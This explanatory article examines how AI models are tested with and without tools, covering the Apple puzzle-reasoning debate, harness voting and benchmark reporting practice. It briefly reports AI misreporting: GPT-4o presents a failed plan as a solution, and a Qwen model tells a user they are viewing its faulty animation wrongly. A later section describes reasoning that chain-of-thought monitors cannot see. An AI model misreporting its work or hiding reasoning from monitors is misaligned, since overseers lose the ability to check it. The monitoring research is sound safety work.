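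The technology news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said the paper was a joke and full of errors. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire" that readers couldn't tell apart from serious submissions. One error was in the length calculation, which at first assumed a model would write the whole list again after every move.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argues that Apple's findings still stand and that people were sharing a joke as if it refuted them. Objections made as a joke can still be correct, as the one about River Crossing was, and other researchers have repeated the test with code more carefully.

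### The same puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models, with five attempts at each puzzle size. The table shows how many attempts DeepSeek-R1 got right without tools, when it worked through its own code in text, and when Python ran its code.

| Puzzle | No tools | Code worked through by the model | Code run by Python |
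|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 a side | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With Python, all four models solved the Tower of Hanoi every time, up to 13 disks. As in Tong and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came from having Python execute the code.

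The Checker Jumping result is harder to explain. No model solved the puzzle at any size tested, even with Python, although three checkers a side can form only 140 arrangements and a simple program could try them all. Either the models wrote faulty programs or the grading program rejected the format of their output. Faulty programs would support the view that models succeed at Hanoi partly because they have seen its solution many times.

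The River Crossing scores are also a problem. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and they report that DeepSeek-R1 solved four out of five puzzles with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. But those puzzles have no solution with Apple's three-person boat. Song and colleagues must have used a larger boat or a faulty checker, so these scores are poor evidence of what Python adds.

Khan and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's test lacked tools rather than the ability to reason, and call this lack of tools an "agentic gap". Without tools, o4-mini couldn't solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved that puzzle and one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it found the mistake by simulating the plan and then switched to a method that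 worked. GPT-4o also had Python, but ran a wrong plan for the larger puzzle and presented the result as a solution.

This is better evidence of problem-solving than a Hanoi program, because o4-mini had to detect that its plan had failed and replace it. But the evidence comes from a few conversations, and the larger puzzle is easier than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs.

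### Smaller steps without a program

If the length of the answer were the main problem, a model should do better when it has to list only a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for a fixed number of moves, then starting a new request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth without progress.

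The same model did very well on River Crossing when the puzzles had solutions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which needs far fewer crossings but has very few valid solutions. A long solution that repeats one simple pattern can therefore be easier for a model than a short one that requires a search.

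*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) let models play Hanoi through a tool that made one move at a time. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the model didn't have to keep track of the disks. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, often repeating the same moves when they returned to an earlier position.

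Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once may let a model rely on a memorised one. Their results come from single runs of two models, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain, but they show that access to a tool isn't enough by itself. Python helped in Song and colleagues' test because it carried out the whole procedure, whereas the model using Su and colleagues' tool had to make every decision itself.

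### How newer models do

In 2026, models could complete much longer solutions without code, but only with substantial help from the harness. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy for Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt and asked for one move per request, giving the model only the current position. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time.

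An error rate of 8% would ruin a 4,095-move solution, but voting can correct most of the errors. Suppose the software asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k).

If e is 8% on every move, the chance of solving the 12-disk puzzle is about 7% with a required lead of three votes and about 98% with a required lead of five. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and others used this kind of voting to get a model through about a million Hanoi moves.

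Voting fails when a model is usually wrong about a particular move. On Checker Jumping, both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 had a few positions in the larger puzzles where they chose the wrong move more than half the time. If a model chooses the wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a wrong move to 77%. Pushkin and Abbé avoided this by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

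That score reflects both the model and the harness, which kept track of the position and counted the votes. Without such help, models still struggled with long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and reports that performance collapsed sharply as the puzzles grew. Neither study covers the models released in late 2026.

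### Does writing the program show reasoning?

Neither side thinks listing thousands of moves in text is a good way to solve the puzzle. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, defends Apple's paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, but he also says that people invented computers for just this sort of large, tedious problem. The two sides disagree about what a model's failure to list the moves shows.

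According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation group METR argues that a model functionally understands the puzzle if it can explain an approach and write a working script. Chan also sees the shorter reasoning on large puzzles as good judgment, because it makes sense to look for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. Chat products come with a code interpreter, so Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without one. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a similar point about people. Someone who had to produce 32,767 moves would look up a method, check it and write a program, which the article counts as reasoning.

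Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so letting a model write one reveals little about what it understands. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the paper wasn't just about solving the puzzle, and pointed out that models did no better when they only had to follow a procedure they were given.

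The O'Reilly article also describes an experience that fits the recall explanation. Qwen3-30B wrote a Hanoi program that worked the first time, but its animation showed the tower upside down, with large disks on small ones. When told about this, the model replied that the user must be looking at it the wrong way. A standard program for the puzzle is much easier to find online than an animated version. Still, this is one anecdote, and the moves were correct.

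Neither test would be a good way to check a student's understanding. Asking for a list of 1,023 moves is like setting an integral with a thousand steps, where one slip would make a student who knew the method look like one who didn't. Asking for a Hanoi program is like asking for a famous proof, which the student could have memorised.

Apple's results are therefore good evidence that the 2025 models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in text, but not that they failed to understand the puzzle. Whether they "failed to reason" depends on whether reasoning includes carrying out such a procedure without mistakes. Marcus acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but he expects more from a machine with far more memory.

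### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

A better test would use a new puzzle whose rules the researchers generate at random, so that no solution is available online. It would have four conditions:

| | The model carries out the method | Python carries out the method |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to find the method | Tests both abilities | Tests finding a method |
| The researchers supply the method | Tests following a method | Tests turning a method into code |

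If models write Hanoi programs mainly from memory, they should do much worse at writing equally short programs for the new puzzle. If they can find methods but make mistakes carrying them out, their programs should work, and their unaided answers should be right for small puzzles but get worse as the puzzles grow. A model that can't follow a supplied method even on small puzzles is failing for some reason other than the number of steps.

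The questions should also have short answers. For example, a researcher could ask which disk moves on move 700. By the halving rule, 700 halves to 350 and then to 175, which is odd, so the third-smallest disk moves. The answer is a single number, so the output limit can't be the reason a model gets it wrong.

Koplow and colleagues' switch puzzle comes close to this design. On the long versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 usually succeeded when they could run code and almost never when they couldn't. The puzzle was built for the experiment, so the models are unlikely to have memorised a solution, though they may have used familiar programming techniques. Its answer is short, so length can't explain the failures without code, and all of those attempts ran to completion.

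This supports Chan's view that 2026 models can find a method and express it as a program. But the two Qwen models in the same study almost always failed to apply a working program by hand, much like the models that Apple's researchers had given the Hanoi procedure. Researchers could test how far this weakness extends to stronger models by giving Sol and Opus the method and having them apply it by hand to increasingly long puzzles.

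## When is the unaided score the one that matters?

Which score matters depends on the decision. A firm that wants a model to total its invoices has little reason to care how well the model adds without Python, but a safety researcher who relies on reading a model's reasoning needs to know what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

| Decision | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| Which product to buy for a fixed calculation | Accuracy of the whole system, with its usual tools |
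| Whether a change in training or design improved a model | Accuracy without tools |
| How much harm a model could enable | Best performance with tools |
| How far people can rely on reading a model's reasoning | Accuracy with neither tools nor written steps |

In the last row, the model has to answer at once. This is stricter than answering unaided, which still lets the model write out its reasoning first.

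### Buying a system, studying training and assessing harm

Suppose a firm is choosing between two models to total its invoices. The first gets 80% of totals right unaided and 99% when it can run code, while the second gets 90% and 97%. The firm should buy the first if its staff will always have the code interpreter. If the firm plans to save one program and reuse it, even the 99% is only a rough guide, because the totals will depend on whether that particular program is right.

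The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, publishes advice for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing a model under conditions close to those in which people will use it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, is about assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, which is even closer to what a buyer wants to know.

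The unaided score matters to a researcher studying what models learn in training, because tools can hide the differences between them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares model designs by testing what each has learned. In one task, the prompt names a person and asks for the year of birth, and every model scores at least 99.1%. In a harder version, the model must first identify a second person without writing anything down. Most models do little better than guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reach about 50%. If software identified the second person for them, all the models would probably score about 99% again.

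An unaided test can also be too hard to be useful. When most models score near chance, the results don't show which design is better.

An evaluator assessing harm has to assume that an attacker has a computer, so a low score without tools would be falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

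Limits on a test can have the same effect. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it completes with 80% reliability, based on how long they take human experts. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens. A model that is still making progress when it reaches the limit will look less capable than it is.

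Finding a model's best performance usually means trying different prompts and settings. If testers do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they may choose settings that suit only those questions. The Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, adjust the prompts on 150 and keep 46 for the final score. A score of 80% on 46 questions has a standard error of about six points, so splitting works much better with a larger benchmark.

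### Why take the computer away?

A test that withholds a computer is pointless for the buyer and the harm evaluator, because anyone who uses a model can also use a computer.

One reply is that a model needs its own understanding to choose a program and judge the result. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), a benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images, contains a good example. Models can run code and inspect the images with tools. One image shows a gel that separates proteins by weight, and the model has to find spot 22 and read its approximate weight from a scale at the side. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons.

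Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale in pixels and calculated a weight of about 53 for the printed label "22" and 48.7 for the faint spot itself. It used the spot and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 drew grids and reference lines and looked at the image 20 times, but answered 50–70, apparently because it measured from the label. The calculation works equally well for either point, so code can't correct a model that picks the wrong one. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly after enlarging the image once, without measuring anything.

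Image questions like these remain hard for the best models, even with tools. Artificial Analysis ran each question three times and counted it only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 of the 161 questions (64%), and GPT-6 Astra got two fewer. Astra failed about a quarter of the questions on all three runs. Using tools more often didn't reliably help. Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%.

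This shows that a model's own understanding matters, but not that a tester has to withhold tools to measure it, since a test with tools revealed Grok's mistake. Running Grok on the same image without tools would help explain the mistake. If it gave the wrong range again, it probably misread the image from the start. If it gave the right one, its measurements may have caused the error.

Another reply is that there is no program for many tasks, such as judging which customers sound annoyed, so a model has to do them unaided. A benchmark that mixes these tasks with calculations can hide how well a model does on them. Suppose half the questions are calculations and half are judgments about emails. When both models can run code, model A gets 100% of the calculations and 60% of the judgments right, and model B gets 90% and 68%. A leads by 80% to 79% overall, but B is the better choice for reading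 emails. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show this without taking away the models' tools.

The case for withholding tools is much stronger when someone needs to know what a model can do internally. Researchers comparing designs need to know this, as does anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaves nothing to read

AI companies look for misbehaviour partly by having other models read a model's chain of thought. This check can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To measure how much it could miss, a tester has to withhold the code interpreter as well as written reasoning, because the model could otherwise do its working in code. OpenAI therefore includes tasks that require the model to give a number immediately.

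Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The model got 45% right when it had to answer immediately, 51% when the prompt stated each problem five times, and 90.6% with written reasoning.

Filler text helped about as much as repeating the problem, even when the filler was only the numbers from 1 to 300. A model computes on every token it reads, and the extra tokens apparently let it do more work on the problem. None of that work appears in the output, which contains only the answer.

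Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. With the problem repeated, the model solved about half of those it estimated would take three to four minutes. These times are rough because they are the model's own estimates. Greenblatt avoided most well-known problem sets, including past AIME papers, because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% of their questions regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised many of the answers.

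Newer models can do more. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of which require several facts in sequence. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. One question is about an airport named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing the airport's city less directly.

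| City the airport serves | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between Astra's 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is too large to be chance. Even the 20% may include lucky guesses, because most surnames have four to ten letters and a guess within that range would be right about one time in seven. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though neither ever decoded a message in an unfamiliar cipher.

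Subramani cites early indications that Astra can immediately answer competition problems that take people about 30 minutes, whereas earlier models could do so only for problems that take people two to three minutes. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that UK AISI's tests suggest roughly a tenfold increase. But Astra often got the airport questions wrong, even though someone who knew the relevant facts could answer them in under two minutes. The 30-minute figure therefore applies to competition mathematics, not to reasoning in general.

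It isn't clear what caused the improvement. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern about Astra's looped design, which reuses the same layers of computation. Several feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compare designs on this point. It builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, the length of the longest chain of computations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Redwood wants companies to disclose how far their designs allow hidden reasoning. But depth may be a poor guide to ability. According to Subramani, Astra's depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, far less than the tenfold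 increase in problem length. Subramani suspects that looping helps anyway, by giving the model several chances to recall a fact.

Training also affects how much of the available depth a model uses. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment in which small models trained on a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead within the computation for a single token. Models that had to discover a strategy themselves, with feedback only on the final goal, managed far fewer steps. A company could therefore increase a model's hidden reasoning by changing how it trains the model, without changing its design.

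OpenAI tested Astra with its reasoning switched off, which it has no plans to let customers do. The result still matters because it indicates how complex a task Astra could complete without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Official guidance on tools and harnesses

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the most relevant official guidance, AI 800-2. These voluntary draft guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running them on language models and agents, and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's July guidance still cites that draft, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version.

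Researchers at Princeton called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as a goal and urged NIST to give reliability more weight. NIST's AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores, uses results from 22 models to show how testers can often estimate uncertainty more precisely.

The Network leaves tests of tool-using agents out of its guidance and refers testers to NIST's draft and other documents. Some of its general advice still applies to tools. It tells testers to measure the parts of an ability separately, which is a good argument for reporting scores with and without tools. It also says that testers should always grade answers the same way, but may prompt models differently to find each one's best performance.

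### What to report

Someone testing models on the invoice lists, for example, could report the following:

1. The tools the model could use, including the interpreter's libraries and any internet access, and the limits on time, tokens and tool calls.
2. The share of attempts in which the model used each tool, and the average number of calls.
3. Scores with and without tools on the same questions, and how many questions the model got right in only one condition. A rise from 70 to 80 correct answers out of 100 could mean that tools fixed ten answers and spoiled none, or that they fixed 25 and spoiled 15. Using the same questions also makes small differences easier to detect. If repeating the problem had no effect, a gap as large as Greenblatt's six points would appear about once in 100 comparisons between two separate sets of 907 problems, but less than once in a million when both conditions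 use the same set.
4. The number of attempts at each question, with both pass@1 and the share of questions the model got right every time.
5. The exact wordings of the prompt, and each model's score under each one.
6. The harness's code, the programs the model wrote, their outputs and the full transcripts, saved with the model's version and settings. For a wrong total, another tester could then rerun the program and see whether the program was wrong or the model misreported its output.
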